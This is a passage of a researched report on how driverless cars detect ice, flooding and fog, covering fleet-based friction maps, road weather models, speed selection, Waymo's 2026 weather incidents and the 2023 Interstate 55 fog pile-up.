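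These figures are probably too high. The four-second samples start only a tenth of a second apart, so neighbouring ones share nearly all their data, and the researchers divided individual samples, not whole drives, between training and testing. A model could therefore score well because it had trained on samples nearly identical to the test ones. The researchers acknowledge this and also show results from separate drives, but they don't calculate error rates for them. On those drives, the network sometimes detected snow on dry roads when the car accelerated or braked.

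If 1 per cent of a car's driving were on snow or ice, a 2 per cent error rate on good roads would make about two out of three individual snow reports from the trees wrong. The system therefore reports snow only when at least 80 per cent of its last 30 results agree, which delays the warning by about three seconds. A car at 100 km/h covers 83 m in that time and crosses a 20 m patch of ice in less than one second, so the method is better suited to detecting that a whole road has turned slippery. In the hardest case, the model may not be able to tell black ice from a wet road, because it has never been tested on wet roads.

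### Volkswagen's map of slippery roads

Combining readings from many cars can correct some of these errors. Volkswagen does this on a large scale through its software company CARIAD and CARIAD's Swedish subsidiary, NIRA Dynamics. Audi's 2021 company statement *Precise data for greater safety* describes the process. Each car estimates grip from its wheel speeds and acceleration during normal driving. An earlier version of the service relied on cruder signs, such as the activation of stability control. The car removes identifying information and sends the estimate to NIRA's servers, which combine it with readings from other cars and with weather data. The mapping company HERE then sends dashboard warnings to cars in or approaching the slippery area.

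According to CARIAD's *Connected fleet reveals invisible black ice hotspots* (2026), the group's cars in Germany registered about 2.54 million slipperiness alerts between 1 December 2025 and 31 January 2026, seven times the 360,116 of the same period a year earlier. More than two million connected cars supplied the data, and their readings reached the central platform within seconds. CARIAD attributes the increase to freezing rain and long periods of frost. But it doesn't say how much the fleet grew or whether the software changed between the two winters, so the weather may not explain the whole increase. The company's published fleet sizes don't show a clear trend either, since Audi expected more than three million contributing cars in 2022 and the 2026 figure is given only as more than two million.

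The local differences matter more for a self-driving car. In the Berlin districts of Marzahn-Hellersdorf and Lichtenberg, CARIAD counted more than 30 alerts per 100,000 km driven. In Spandau, on the other side of the city, it counted fewer than 10. In Munich the alerts were concentrated in the centre, particularly in Altstadt-Lehel and Ludwigsvorstadt. CARIAD attributes the differences to a mixture of local climate, soil and built surroundings, and argues that weather warnings for a whole region miss them.

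Dividing by distance corrects for heavier traffic but not for differences in driving. Cars in a city centre brake and pull away more often, so they have more chances per kilometre to detect slippery ground. This may explain part of the pattern in Munich. CARIAD's statement also gives no figures for four things a planner in a driverless car would need to know: the accuracy of the grip estimates, the share of false alerts, the icy stretches the fleet missed, and the age of the data when a driver receives a warning.

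### How the readings are combined

NIRA's engineers explain their method in the Aurora program's *Assessment of Connected Vehicle Friction Measurement Data on DOT Winter Maintenance* (2024), which describes a trial for a partnership of American highway agencies. Each reading gives a lower and an upper limit for the grip. A range is appropriate because a car that brakes gently without much slip shows only that the grip is at least as high as the force it used. The system divides the road into 75-foot (23 m) sections. For each section and ten-minute period, it keeps the lowest upper limit and the highest lower limit that any car reported.

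Suppose one car reports that grip on a section of road is between 0.55 and 0.9, and another reports 0.15 to 0.4. The lowest upper limit (0.4) is below the highest lower limit (0.55), so the two readings contradict each other, perhaps because only one car touched the ice. The trial classed a section as slippery if its lowest upper limit was below 0.61, so the second car's reading is enough to class this one as slippery.

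For longer stretches of road, the engineers used a traffic-light signal. It turned red if more than 10 per cent of the measured sections were slippery, yellow between 1 and 10 per cent, and green if more than 3 per cent of all sections had good grip. Red and yellow also required at least two slippery sections. The engineers then steadied the signal by including data from the past hour. This removed a brief red signal that they thought was probably caused by a car on the hard shoulder, but the change could also hide a real patch of ice that only one car had crossed. These rules were for setting speed limits on American roads, and the German warnings may use others.

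In Parleys Canyon, Utah, the signal indicated slippery conditions several hours before the authorities lowered the speed limit, but it was green for part of the time the lower limit was in force. The result is encouraging, although a speed limit does not measure grip and NIRA was assessing its own product. A separate study of five storms compared the readings with roadside photographs and found hourly data useful for winter maintenance. *A Method for Obtaining Reference Friction Values for Validation* (2024) explains why stronger evidence is scarce. Engineers can measure grip with a full emergency stop on a test track, but on a real road the surface may change within metres and bends often prevent such a stop.

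Lajewski (2022) partly solved this problem in *Friction Potential Estimation for Autonomous Driving*, a doctoral thesis written at Daimler. A test car briefly braked one wheel until its anti-lock system intervened, and repeated this at 74 points on public roads over six months. Similar tests on icy roads could provide the missing check on the fleet's estimates.

### Old readings and empty roads

A shared map can show ice only after a car has driven on it. For the first car on a newly frozen bridge, the map has either no reading or one from an hour earlier, when the road was only wet. On Interstate 70 west of Denver in February 2024, the share of slippery readings rose above 10 per cent at 7 p.m., fell back by 10 p.m. after maintenance crews had worked on the road, and passed 10 per cent again at midnight. A reading from 10:30 p.m. would have been badly out of date two hours later.

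Coverage is poorest on quiet roads. If one car in twenty is connected, a road used by 60 cars an hour has a connected car pass every 20 minutes on average. With only six cars an hour, as on a country road at night perhaps, the average gap is over three hours, and the car that passes may not brake on the ice. In the Aurora program's trial, night-time traffic on one stretch of Interstate 70 was too thin for a reliable signal just as snow was settling. The signal was also weak on a Utah route used mainly by lorries, because the data come from passenger cars. Iowa DOT's *Using Connected Vehicle Data to Enhance Winter Safety* (2024) warns road agencies that the data may not be worth buying where few connected cars drive.

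Coverage can even fall because a road is slippery. Early in the American trial, the number of measured sections dropped unexpectedly whenever grip was low. Nearly all the cars had four-wheel drive, but the engineers had set up the software for a market where most cars have two-wheel drive. Two-wheel-drive cars have undriven wheels, which roll almost freely and so give a good measure of the car's true speed. After the engineers corrected the software, coverage on slippery roads quadrupled.

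A missing warning can therefore mean either a good road or an unmeasured one. The difference may not matter much for a human driver who gets an occasional useful alert, but it matters a great deal for a driverless car, so the map should mark the two cases separately. The American trial did this by leaving stretches with too little data white.

Road agencies can put up with gaps more easily, because they need an overall picture of where to send gritting lorries. The European Transport Safety Council's *Sweden uses real-time car data to detect slippy roads* (2025) reports that the Swedish road agency pays about €635,000 a year for readings from Volvo and NIRA. It receives 300 million measurement points, compared with 3,000 from the test vehicles it used before. Better gritting also helps self-driving cars, including those that never receive the data.

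Volkswagen wants to use the map more directly, for automated driving. CARIAD's *How swarm data is paving the way for automated driving* (2024) presents it as a basis for Level 3, at which the car drives itself in certain conditions and a person must take over on request. It argues that only a network of cars can provide information about the road kilometres ahead, which is beyond the range of any car's own sensors. CARIAD's *Getting a grip on road conditions* announces that the company will fill gaps in the data by adding outside sources such as weather services.

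### Inferring ice from the weather

Weather data exist for every road at every hour, but forecasts usually give the temperature of the air. A road weather model calculates the temperature of the road surface. Karsisto (2024), in *RoadSurf 1.1*, describes the model of the Finnish Meteorological Institute, which starts from a balance of heat:

G = R − E + H + T

Here G is the heat flowing into the ground, R the radiation the road absorbs minus what it emits, E the heat lost to evaporation, H the heat gained from the air and T the heat from passing traffic. R is strongly negative on the clear nights that favour black ice. The model divides the ground into 16 layers and calculates how heat moves between them, so it accounts for warmth the road stored during the day. It can also allow for buildings and trees, which shade the road from the sun and reduce the heat it loses to the sky.

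Before each forecast in Karsisto's tests, the model ran on two days of observations so that the ground temperatures could settle. During the last three hours of that run, it can adjust the incoming radiation until its surface temperature is within 0.1 °C of a roadside station's measurement. It then tracks the water, snow, ice and black ice on the road. Rain adds water, and traffic wears away every layer. The model turns all the water to ice as soon as the surface falls below the freezing limit, a simplification that can make ice appear too early.

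Near 0 °C, a small temperature error can make the model predict ice instead of water, or the reverse. At a station in Porvoo in December 2022, the model's temperature was slightly too low during the day, so it predicted ice where the sensors found water. A driver relying on it would have been needlessly careful. In the evening its temperature was slightly too high, and it predicted that the ice would melt while the real road became snowy and icy, which would have made the driver too confident.

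Even so, such a model indicates the road's surface temperature much better than a thermometer on the car. Almkvist, David and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety in Cold Climates*, compared the two using data from roadside stations and vehicles. They wanted to reduce how often a self-driving car leaves its operational design domain, and so has to stop or hand over control, when the road is fine. The rate of correct detections rose from 67 per cent with the air thermometer to 94 per cent with the model. The area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.917 to 0.985.

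They also calculated that a car combining a dashboard camera with its air thermometer should detect 93 per cent of slippery occasions, but with a false-warning rate as high as 73 per cent. The vehicles often measured wet or moist surfaces below 0 °C that winter maintenance had kept from becoming slippery, and a camera has trouble distinguishing these from ice. A better temperature estimate cannot fully solve this problem, because it does not show where crews have spread salt.

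Lajewski ran into the same problem. The thesis used weather stations, rain radar and data from a test car to classify what lay between tyre and road, and the classification was right more than 90 per cent of the time. Combining it with measurements of the asphalt left a 1.9 per cent risk of overestimating the grip, of which missed ice and snow accounted for 1.5 percentage points. Lajewski concludes that the classification is unlikely to improve much without information from the winter service about where it has ploughed and gritted. Road agencies could supply this, and it would probably help more than another sensor on the car.

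### Choosing a speed from an uncertain estimate

The car must choose one speed from several uncertain estimates of grip. Suppose it can detect obstacles 100 m ahead, the true grip is 0.3, and its brakes respond after half a second. Its highest safe speed is then 82 km/h. If it overestimates the grip by 0.2, at 0.5, it will drive at 104 km/h and hit a stopped vehicle at about 66 km/h. If it underestimates the grip by the same amount, at 0.1, it will drive at 49 km/h and take about five minutes longer to cover 10 km than it would at 82 km/h.

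The planner should therefore work from a lower bound, as in the Finnish camera experiments. Svensson and Törngren use the average estimate minus 1.96 standard deviations, and the true grip should fall below that value only 2.5 per cent of the time. With an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the car would plan for a grip of about 0.3. If an overestimate is k times as bad as an underestimate of the same size, the value that does the least harm on average has a 1/(k + 1) chance of being too high. Choosing 2.5 per cent therefore means treating an overestimate as 39 times as bad. Someone who considers a crash worse than that should choose a lower value.

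Svensson and Törngren simulated a lorry that entered a bend at 43 km/h just as the grip fell from 0.8 to 0.4. When it relied only on measurements from its wheels, it slid into the opposing lane, because its last good reading came from before the steady drive up to the bend. With a camera's rough classification of the road ahead, it slowed down in time. But too much caution can also cause a crash. In another simulation, an obstacle appeared 20 m ahead of the vehicle, which was travelling at 72 km/h on a surface with excellent grip. The camera could classify the road only as dry, so the planner assumed the lowest grip in that class, 0.6 instead of the true 1.0. The planner found no way past, and the vehicle hit the obstacle at about 63 km/h.

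Combining the two estimates worked in both situations. The car used the camera's cautious estimate for the distant road, and switched to the wheels' more precise estimate for the road nearby as soon as the lorry began to swerve. These were simulations with assumed errors for each kind of estimate, not tests of real sensors. But the approach is sensible, because a car should choose its speed cautiously beforehand and use all the available grip in an emergency.

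The car must also detect when its estimate of grip was wrong. In the slip table, the force on ice hardly rises after 1 per cent slip. When Zhou and colleagues' controller detects this flattening, it stops learning from the data, which no longer fit its tyre model, and gradually lowers the grip it assumes. The planner then recalculates the route and speed. In simulations with grip between 0.2 and 1.05, the car took 24.4 per cent less time than one that used a fixed, cautious value for grip.

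When nothing is known about the road, Svensson and Törngren's method assumes that the grip lies between 0.1 and 1.0. A car that plans for the lower limit can drive at most 70 km/h, the maximum for smooth ice with a 200 m detection range. On a mild afternoon, a road weather model can rule out ice and let the car drive faster. On a freezing night, the limit remains 70 km/h on a country road where no connected car has passed for hours.

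## Waymo's driverless cars in winter and on flooded streets

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, says it judges winter road conditions from its cars' sensors, the feel of the road through the wheels, the behaviour of other traffic and warnings from the rest of its fleet. It can also take every car in a city off the road until the weather improves, which few private drivers would accept. It did this several times in 2026 because of flooding.

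### Four kinds of surface

Waymo says in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) that its software can distinguish snow, slush, ice and normal road surface. When a car detects lower traction, it automatically changes its speed, acceleration and braking. Waymo doesn't say whether a wet road counts as normal, which matters most for black ice. It also doesn't explain what a car does when its sources of information conflict, for example when the road looks wet but the wheels slip.

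Other road users can provide the earliest warning of ice, since a car sliding 100 m ahead reveals ice that no camera could identify at that distance. But the road may still be icy when traffic looks normal, because cars at a steady speed can cross black ice without visibly slipping.

When a Waymo car finds a slippery patch, it also sends the location to the rest of the fleet, according to Robert Chen, the company's product lead for weather, who is quoted in *Is Waymo ready for winter?* (Hawkins, 2025). Waymo (2022) had already described combining its cars' observations to map fog as it moved across San Francisco, and detecting drizzle that wets the roads.

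A patch of ice is much smaller than a fog bank, so the number of cars matters more. Denver officials say Waymo has 60 cars there in an area of 50 square miles, according to Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars*. Suppose the area has 20 miles of street per square mile and every car averages 12 mph around the clock. The cars would drive a combined 720 miles each hour on 1,000 miles of street, so one would pass a given spot about every 83 minutes on average, which is long enough for a wet road to freeze. The gap would be much longer on a side street.

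Waymo has added stronger heaters and tiny wipers for the lidar on the roof to keep the sensors clear. Waymo (2026) says that lidar and radar can take over when a camera's view is limited. The engineer Rajamani, interviewed in MPR News' *Waymo is coming to Minneapolis* (2025), says that lidar can help a car locate itself when snow hides the lanes but works less well while snow is falling. Clean sensors help a car find lanes and obstacles in winter but do little to reveal black ice.

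### What Waymo has measured

Chen told Hawkins that the system could already handle black ice, citing freezing weather in Austin the previous winter. Waymo also tests its cars on closed courses, where they lose traction on ice, and simulates rare events such as the 2025 snowfall in New Orleans. But the claim about black ice is only an assertion, because none of these accounts includes figures for how often the cars recognise ice, how far ahead they do so, or how often they mistake a wet road for an icy one. Chen also said that snow often makes up less than 5 per cent of the company's driving data, and rarer conditions a fraction of a per cent.

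In September 2026, Waymo reported 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over 270 million driverless miles. Its cars drove those miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, where snow is rare or absent. National Law Review's *New Study Finds Waymo Vehicles Crash Far Less Than Human Drivers* summarises a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymo vehicles had 85 per cent fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile. Skidding on ice often causes such crashes, but the summary has no separate figure for icy roads.

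These results are good evidence that the cars drive safely in ordinary conditions, but they provide little information about driving on ice. A company that suspends service in the worst weather will log few miles in it.

### Driving in snow, and who was on board

By October 2025, Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, in places such as upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. That equals less than 0.1% of the 100 million driverless miles it had completed by then.

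The next winter gave Waymo less experience than it might have hoped for, at least in Denver. Fish (2026) reports in *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout* that the company was testing there with people in the driver's seat. Metzger calls that winter the city's hottest and driest in nearly a century. In March, Waymo released footage of its cars on snowy streets in six places. Hunt (2026) notes that the cars in Philadelphia were on a freshly ploughed street with a light dusting of snow, while those in New York City, Denver and Detroit faced tougher conditions. The Philadelphia cars also had a driver on board.

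Waymo carried its first public riders in Denver on 1 September 2026. It began with selected users of its app and planned to add others gradually, according to Prentzel's *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday* (2026). By November, police had attended four minor crashes involving its cars and had not blamed Waymo for any of them. Waymo was still testing in snow late that month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

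Waymo removed the safety drivers from its cars in Detroit in October. Only employees could ride at first, and Waymo had set no date for public service, according to *Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities* (2026). On 10 November, WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) still described the Michigan winter as a test to come.

As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public reports of Waymo carrying paying riders on snow-covered roads, or of one of its cars crashing on ice. The lack of crash reports is weak evidence of safety, because a short slide in an empty car would probably not make the news.

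For now, Waymo's passengers will encounter ice only on city streets, where lower speeds make stopping distances much shorter. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November after several drove into a construction zone, and that the company then suspended freeway rides everywhere.

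### The flooded road in San Antonio

Floods have tested Waymo's handling of dangerous surfaces far more publicly than ice has. Deep water can look like a puddle, just as ice can look like water. A car with a precise map of road heights could in principle calculate the water's depth at any point by subtracting the road's height there from the height of the water's edge. This works because still water is level, so it is less reliable in moving floodwater.

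On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded stretch of a San Antonio road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h), and the water swept it into Salado Creek. Crews recovered it four days later, according to WDBO. WDBO also reports that another empty Waymo had to be pulled out of high water in the city on 4 April.

Waymo's filing with the American regulator NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), shows that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The main problem was therefore the car's response to the water rather than its ability to detect it. Waymo says that on faster roads, its cars may slow but not stop when they detect such water. The recall covered 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems.

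Slowing down is a reasonable response to a wet road, but it doesn't make deep water safe to drive through. A car can usually cope with ice on a level street by driving slowly enough, but on a 10 per cent downhill slope with a friction coefficient (µ) of 0.1, the pull of gravity down the slope equals the maximum braking force, so a moving car can't stop at any speed. Waymo says it responds to low traction by adjusting speed, acceleration and braking, but a car also needs a rule for roads it should not enter.

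Waymo's first remedy, on the day of the incident, was to restrict where and when its cars could drive, using weather-related controls and map changes. The restrictions narrowed the operational design domain to exclude conditions in which a faster road was likely to flood, but left the cars' own response to water largely unchanged. Waymo also told Transport Topics that it was working on additional software safeguards. NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 11 May in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). The final remedy was then still under development, and the regulator asked Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

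### Atlanta and San Francisco

The restrictions failed within weeks, when more than 2 inches (5 cm) of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour of 20 May and several Waymo cars got stuck. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that the streets had flooded before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood advisory. Waymo's weather monitoring uses other inputs besides these alerts, but a restriction that depends on forecasts offers little protection when the forecast is late.

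One of the newspaper's journalists, Rachael Knudsen, was a passenger that day. Her car got stuck in water three times, and a 20-minute journey took two and a half hours. The first time, it had tried to pull over for safety and entered a flooded car park. The second time, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed. The third time, under a bridge, it took the right-hand lane, although other cars were getting through more easily on the left, where the water was shallower. If her account is correct, the second incident was worse than the one in San Antonio, because the car did not slow down. The third suggests that the car made poor use of other road users as a guide, at least on that occasion.

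Waymo suspended service in Atlanta and, by the end of the week, in Nashville and four Texas cities, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*. The Texas suspension was partly a precaution against forecast storms.

In San Francisco on 18 November, some cars got trapped in water, while others apparently stopped because of it and blocked traffic. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026) describes one that stood in a flooded pedestrian crossing while other drivers went around it, and another that stopped in the road and told its passenger to stay inside. A car that is more cautious about water will stop more often at puddles it could have crossed. Phantom braking involves the same trade-off, but a car that stays stopped can block a street for much longer.

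Waymo had been watching the storm for hours and had already reduced the number of cars on the road, according to World Journal's *感恩節風暴逼近 Waymo暫停灣區服務*, a Chinese-language report. It suspended service throughout the Bay Area at about 11 a.m. and resumed the next morning. Five days later it suspended service again at 4 a.m., before the expected storms and exceptionally high tides. On 1 December it also suspended service in Los Angeles during another storm.

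### When to suspend service

Waymo (2019) tells of a father who asked his children every winter how to drive on ice. They would all answer, "We don't!" Not driving is a sensible rule for a driverless fleet in severe conditions. Suspending service protects people even from hazards the cars can't recognise, and it leaves the streets clearer for emergency crews.

Stranded cars can do harm. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times, and people had to move about 60 of them by hand. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. These figures come from GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of Fast Company magazine's reporting.

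A suspension works best if it begins before the roads become dangerous. In the power cut, Waymo (2025) told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves to avoid adding to the congestion. If a city's roads have already iced over, the cars must either make that journey on ice or stay parked. Yet on the Friday before an ice storm in January 2026, with up to an inch of ice forecast, Waymo had not changed its service in Atlanta, though it said it would adjust as necessary, according to Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Robotaxis are all over Atlanta* (2026). Ten months later, it was more cautious in San Francisco, where it suspended service early.

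Suspensions make things harder for people who still have to travel. The second San Francisco suspension came in Thanksgiving week, and by the time it began, forecasters expected less rain and wind than the mayor had first warned of, although the tides remained a threat. The Los Angeles Times article *As storm pounds L.A., businesses scramble to adapt* (2026) reports that Uber offered free rides worth up to $40 to and from designated shelters during the Los Angeles storm. Human drivers therefore kept working while the driverless cars were off the road.

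Whether a suspension prevents injuries depends on what the riders do instead. In normal conditions, Waymo's injury-crash rate is 18 per cent of the human rate. If all the riders switched to cars with human drivers, they would be safer only if the storm multiplied the risk in a Waymo by at least 5.6 times as much as it multiplied the risk in a human-driven car. If half the riders stayed at home, the threshold would drop to 2.8. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell whether ice or flooding exceeds either threshold. Floods that carry cars away could plausibly do so, as could black ice that the system mistakes for a wet road.

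Suspending service across a city makes sense in an ice storm, when the authorities are asking everyone to stay at home, but much less sense when there is black ice on an otherwise clear night. Temperatures in Denver fall below freezing on most winter nights, so a company that stopped whenever ice was possible would hardly run there after dark for months. Whether to suspend service would be largely Waymo's decision, because Colorado law prevents the city from regulating driverless cars.

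On freezing nights, Waymo would do better to close individual roads to its fleet, as it did with its maps after the San Antonio flood. It could avoid bridges, steep streets and shaded stretches that were wet at sunset, unless a recent measurement or a report from the gritting crews showed they were safe. A taxi company can do this fairly easily because it chooses its cars' routes, and most riders would probably prefer a detour to a cancelled ride.

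## Stopped traffic beyond the limit of sight: the Interstate 55 pile-up of 2023

On the morning of 23 October 2023, at least 168 vehicles crashed in fog and smoke on Interstate 55 in Louisiana, and seven people died. In fog, a stopped vehicle may be just beyond the farthest point that the driver can see. The drivers on Interstate 55 were human, but a computer would have faced the same problem.

### What happened on the bridge

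The crashes began before 9 a.m. along a one-mile stretch where the road runs on piers over swamp and open water, according to the trade magazine The Trucker. Marsh fires were burning nearby. Smoke and moisture from damp, smouldering vegetation can mix with cool, nearly saturated air to form an extremely dense fog called superfog, which can cut visibility to less than 10 feet (3 m). The Watchers' *Super fog leads to tragic 158-vehicle pileup on Interstate 55 in Louisiana* (2023) reports that visibility at a nearby weather station was below a quarter of a mile (400 m) from 4 a.m. until just before 10 a.m. Jacobo and Peck (2023), in *8 dead, 63 injured in 'super fog' multi-car pileup on Louisiana highway*, describe near-zero visibility in spots and sharp changes over very short distances. There appears to be no published measurement from the crash site.

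Louisiana State Police's *Driver Arrested for Negligent Homicide After Deadly I-55 Crash* (2024) is the fullest official account of the sequence of crashes, though it focuses on one death. Several minor crashes had blocked the northbound road near milepost 14.3. A 60-year-old man from Missouri managed to stop without hitting the vehicles ahead, but congestion kept him from moving his vehicle off the road. Police attribute his death to the driver of a lorry weighing about 80,000 pounds (36 tonnes), which was still travelling at around 60 mph (97 km/h) just before the fatal crash. They arrested the lorry driver on charges including negligent homicide.

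Vehicles crashed in both directions, and part of the scene caught fire. One survivor heard collisions for at least 30 minutes, according to Transport Topics' *At Least 7 Dead in Massive Louisiana Pileups Due to 'Superfog'*. The police counted 63 injured. They raised the death toll from seven to eight, then lowered it again after forensic examiners identified all the remains, according to Louisiana State Police's *I-55 Multi-Vehicle Crash Update* (2023).

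The National Weather Service had issued a dense fog advisory and mentioned that smoke could bring visibility close to zero. But a regional forecast can't show which part of a bridge has the thickest fog, or that traffic has stopped there. The police statements do not mention any roadside warning. Thirty-six years earlier, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major American crashes, had urged Louisiana to set up a plan for warning motorists on its elevated roads, and named Interstate 55 among them. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1987) followed fog pile-ups on two nearby bridges in which eight people died.

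### Driving within the distance one can see

The safe-speed formula from the first section gives the maximum safe speed for each visibility distance. The table assumes that a vehicle can detect a stopped vehicle at exactly that distance. The self-driving car has a half-second delay and a grip of 0.7. The lorry has a one-second delay, because air brakes respond more slowly, and brakes at 4.5 m/s². The last column uses a delay of 2.5 seconds and braking at 3.4 m/s², the values American road engineers assume for a human driver.

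| Visibility | Self-driving car | Self-driving heavy lorry | Human driver, engineers' values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 255 km/h | 200 km/h | 160 km/h |
| 100 m | 122 km/h | 93 km/h | 68 km/h |
| 50 m | 83 km/h | 62 km/h | 43 km/h |
| 20 m | 49 km/h | 35 km/h | 21 km/h |
| 3 m | 14 km/h | 9 km/h | 4 km/h |

Any legal speed would be safe in 400 m visibility, so the weather station's upper limit was almost no help in judging how fast to drive on the bridge. At 60 mph, the lorry in the table needs 107 m to stop. It covers 27 m before its brakes take hold, so in 20 m visibility it would hit a stationary car at full speed. Fog can also wet the road. If that cuts the grip to 0.4, the safe speed for the car in 50 m visibility falls from 83 to 65 km/h.

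To follow this rule, a car must first estimate how far it can see. People do this with objects at known distances. Police on the Lake Pontchartrain Causeway, a 24-mile toll bridge near Interstate 55, for example, counted the evenly spaced joints in the roadway. A self-driving car could do the same with lane markings or with signposts on its map. The car must then assume that a stopped vehicle is just beyond that distance, even if it has seen no traffic for several minutes. It chooses a speed from which it could stop in time, and repeats the calculation continuously.

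The rule applies before the car enters the fog. If visibility inside a fog bank is 20 m, a car 50 m short of the bank can see about 70 m of road, just enough to stop from 100 km/h on dry asphalt. It should have slowed to 49 km/h by the time it reaches the edge.

### Being hit from behind

A car that obeys this rule may be much slower than the traffic behind it. The man from Missouri obeyed it on Interstate 55 and died because somebody else did not. In January 1995, a vehicle entering dense fog on Interstate 40 in Arkansas slowed from 65 mph to between 35 and 40 mph, and another vehicle hit it from behind. NTSB's *Multiple Vehicle Collision with Fire during Fog near Milepost 118* describes how others then drove into the wreckage at 15 to 60 mph.

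Gonzales and Fontaine (2018), in *Impacts of the I-77 Variable Speed Limit System*, studied a foggy mountain road in Virginia where average speeds in the worst spots were at least 25 mph above the safe speed. The state feared that posting the safe speed would slow only some drivers, so it chose limits between the safe speed and the speed people drove. With 200 feet (61 m) of visibility by day, its model predicts that drivers will average about 46 mph. The safe speed is about 30 mph, and the signs would show roughly 35 mph.

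This is a good argument for slowing gently, but a poor one for keeping up with the traffic. A lorry driver doing 46 mph who takes 2.5 seconds to react needs to see only about 24 m ahead to avoid hitting a car doing 30 mph, but 98 m to avoid a stationary one, far more than the fog allows. A car that keeps up with the traffic can't stop for whatever is ahead, so it risks crashing and becoming a stationary obstacle itself. In thicker fog the lorry may hit the slower car anyway, but the car's movement reduces the impact speed. A lorry that doesn't brake from 60 mph hits a car doing 30 mph at a relative speed of 30 mph, half the speed at which it would hit a stopped one.

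The car should therefore do most of its slowing in clear air, where drivers behind can still see it. Braking gently at 2 m/s², it can slow from 100 km/h to 49 km/h within about 150 m. If it waits until the last moment the formula allows, it has to brake hard at the edge of the fog. *Using Variable Speed Limits to Improve Safety During Fog Events* (Fontaine, 2017) found that many human drivers did not slow down for dense fog until they were in it.

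Hazard lights help because a driver can usually see a bright lamp through fog before the car itself. This gives the driver behind a little more time to brake, though perhaps not enough in a lorry at 60 mph. Some American states restrict the use of hazard lights on a moving vehicle.

Leaving the road, where possible, is better than stopping in a lane. A Level 4 system falls back on bringing the car to a stable stop, which may be the most dangerous thing it can do on a long bridge in fog. A hard shoulder offers limited protection, because a driver swerving around a crash may use it too. Unless something blocks the lane, the car should usually keep moving slowly to the next exit.

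In superfog there may be no safe speed. With 3 m of visibility, a car would have to slow to 14 km/h while lorries approached from behind at motorway speed. The only sound choice is to stay out of the fog, and the car has to make that choice at the last exit before the bridge. Under a procedure in use on the Causeway in 1987, police cleared the bridge when visibility fell below 300 feet (91 m), then led traffic across in convoys with one escort in front and another behind. Everyone then drove at the same speed, which removes much of the danger of being hit from behind. A driverless taxi company could set a similar threshold and send its cars another way.

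### Warnings from beyond the limit of sight

A car's own sensors can't detect that traffic has stopped a kilometre ahead in fog, but a stopped car could broadcast its position by radio to approaching vehicles, or send it through the mobile network to a shared map. One driver on Interstate 55 got a similar warning. He couldn't see the stopped cars, but noticed them on his GPS and braked, according to FOX Weather's *Super fog triggers deadly pileup involving 158 vehicles on I-55*.

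Tennessee now sends such warnings to lorry drivers. The data company INRIX detects sudden slowdowns, and drivers receive a message in the cab 2 to 3 miles before the queue, The Trucker reports, which gives them at least two minutes' notice at 60 mph. The service covers 2,800 miles of road, according to FleetOwner. The NTSB's *Multivehicle Crash in Icy Conditions on Interstate 35 West*, on a 130-vehicle pile-up in Texas in 2021, calls for technology that helps vehicles as well as drivers respond to bad weather.

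These messages can't prevent the first collision, because nobody has stopped yet, but they could prevent many of the later ones. If vehicles kept crashing on Interstate 55 for half an hour, a warning that took even two minutes to arrive would have reached most of the drivers in time to slow down.

Roadside equipment can give a warning before anybody crashes. Tennessee built such a system on Interstate 75 near Calhoun after 99 vehicles collided there in fog on 11 December 1990, killing 12 people and injuring 42. *Tennessee Low Visibility Warning System*, a federal case study, puts the visibility that day at less than 10 feet. The road then already had warning signs with flashing beacons, and the highway patrol could close it. In its recommendations after the crash, the NTSB noted that the patrol had not closed the road for fog in 11 years.

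The new system began operating in 1993. According to *Tennessee DOT Low Visibility Warning System*, an updated version of the case study, nine sensors along a three-mile stretch shine light into the air and measure how much the fog droplets scatter. Radar detectors measure the speed of traffic, which can reveal a queue. A computer alerts operators, and highway patrol officers check the fog by counting the reflective posts they can see, which stand 80 feet apart. Signs begin eight miles before the foggy stretch in each direction, so drivers can slow down while they can still see well.

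The speed limit is normally 70 mph. It drops to 50 mph when visibility is between 1,320 and 480 feet, and to 35 mph between 480 and 240 feet (73 m). Below that, the patrol closes the road and gates block the slip roads. These limits closely match the rule that drivers should be able to stop within the distance they can see. At 240 feet, the engineers' values for a human driver give a safe speed of 34 mph.

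From October 2011 to March 2012, the sensors detected fog 45 times. Operators issued warnings for 31 of these and lowered the speed limit for 12. Between 1993 and the updated study, the road had only one recorded fog-related crash, in 2001, and nobody died in it. That record is encouraging given the road's history, but it doesn't show how much each measure contributed, since officers also wait in the area every morning during the foggy hours. Pile-ups on the scale of the one in 1990 are also rare enough that a road could go many years without one by luck.

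Virginia's system provides better evidence about drivers' behaviour. Its variable limits reduced average speeds by 5 to 6 mph, but many drivers still exceeded the safe speed. Before the system, the crash rate in fog was nearly 8.5 times the rate in clear conditions. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Variable Speed Limits (VSL) cut crash rates by more than half* (2018) summarises the first results, which are based on only two fog crashes after the limits came into force. If the old rate would have produced five crashes in that time, there would still be about a one-in-eight chance of seeing two or fewer. Gonzales and Fontaine call the safety results preliminary and recommend collecting at least three years of data.

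### When no warning comes

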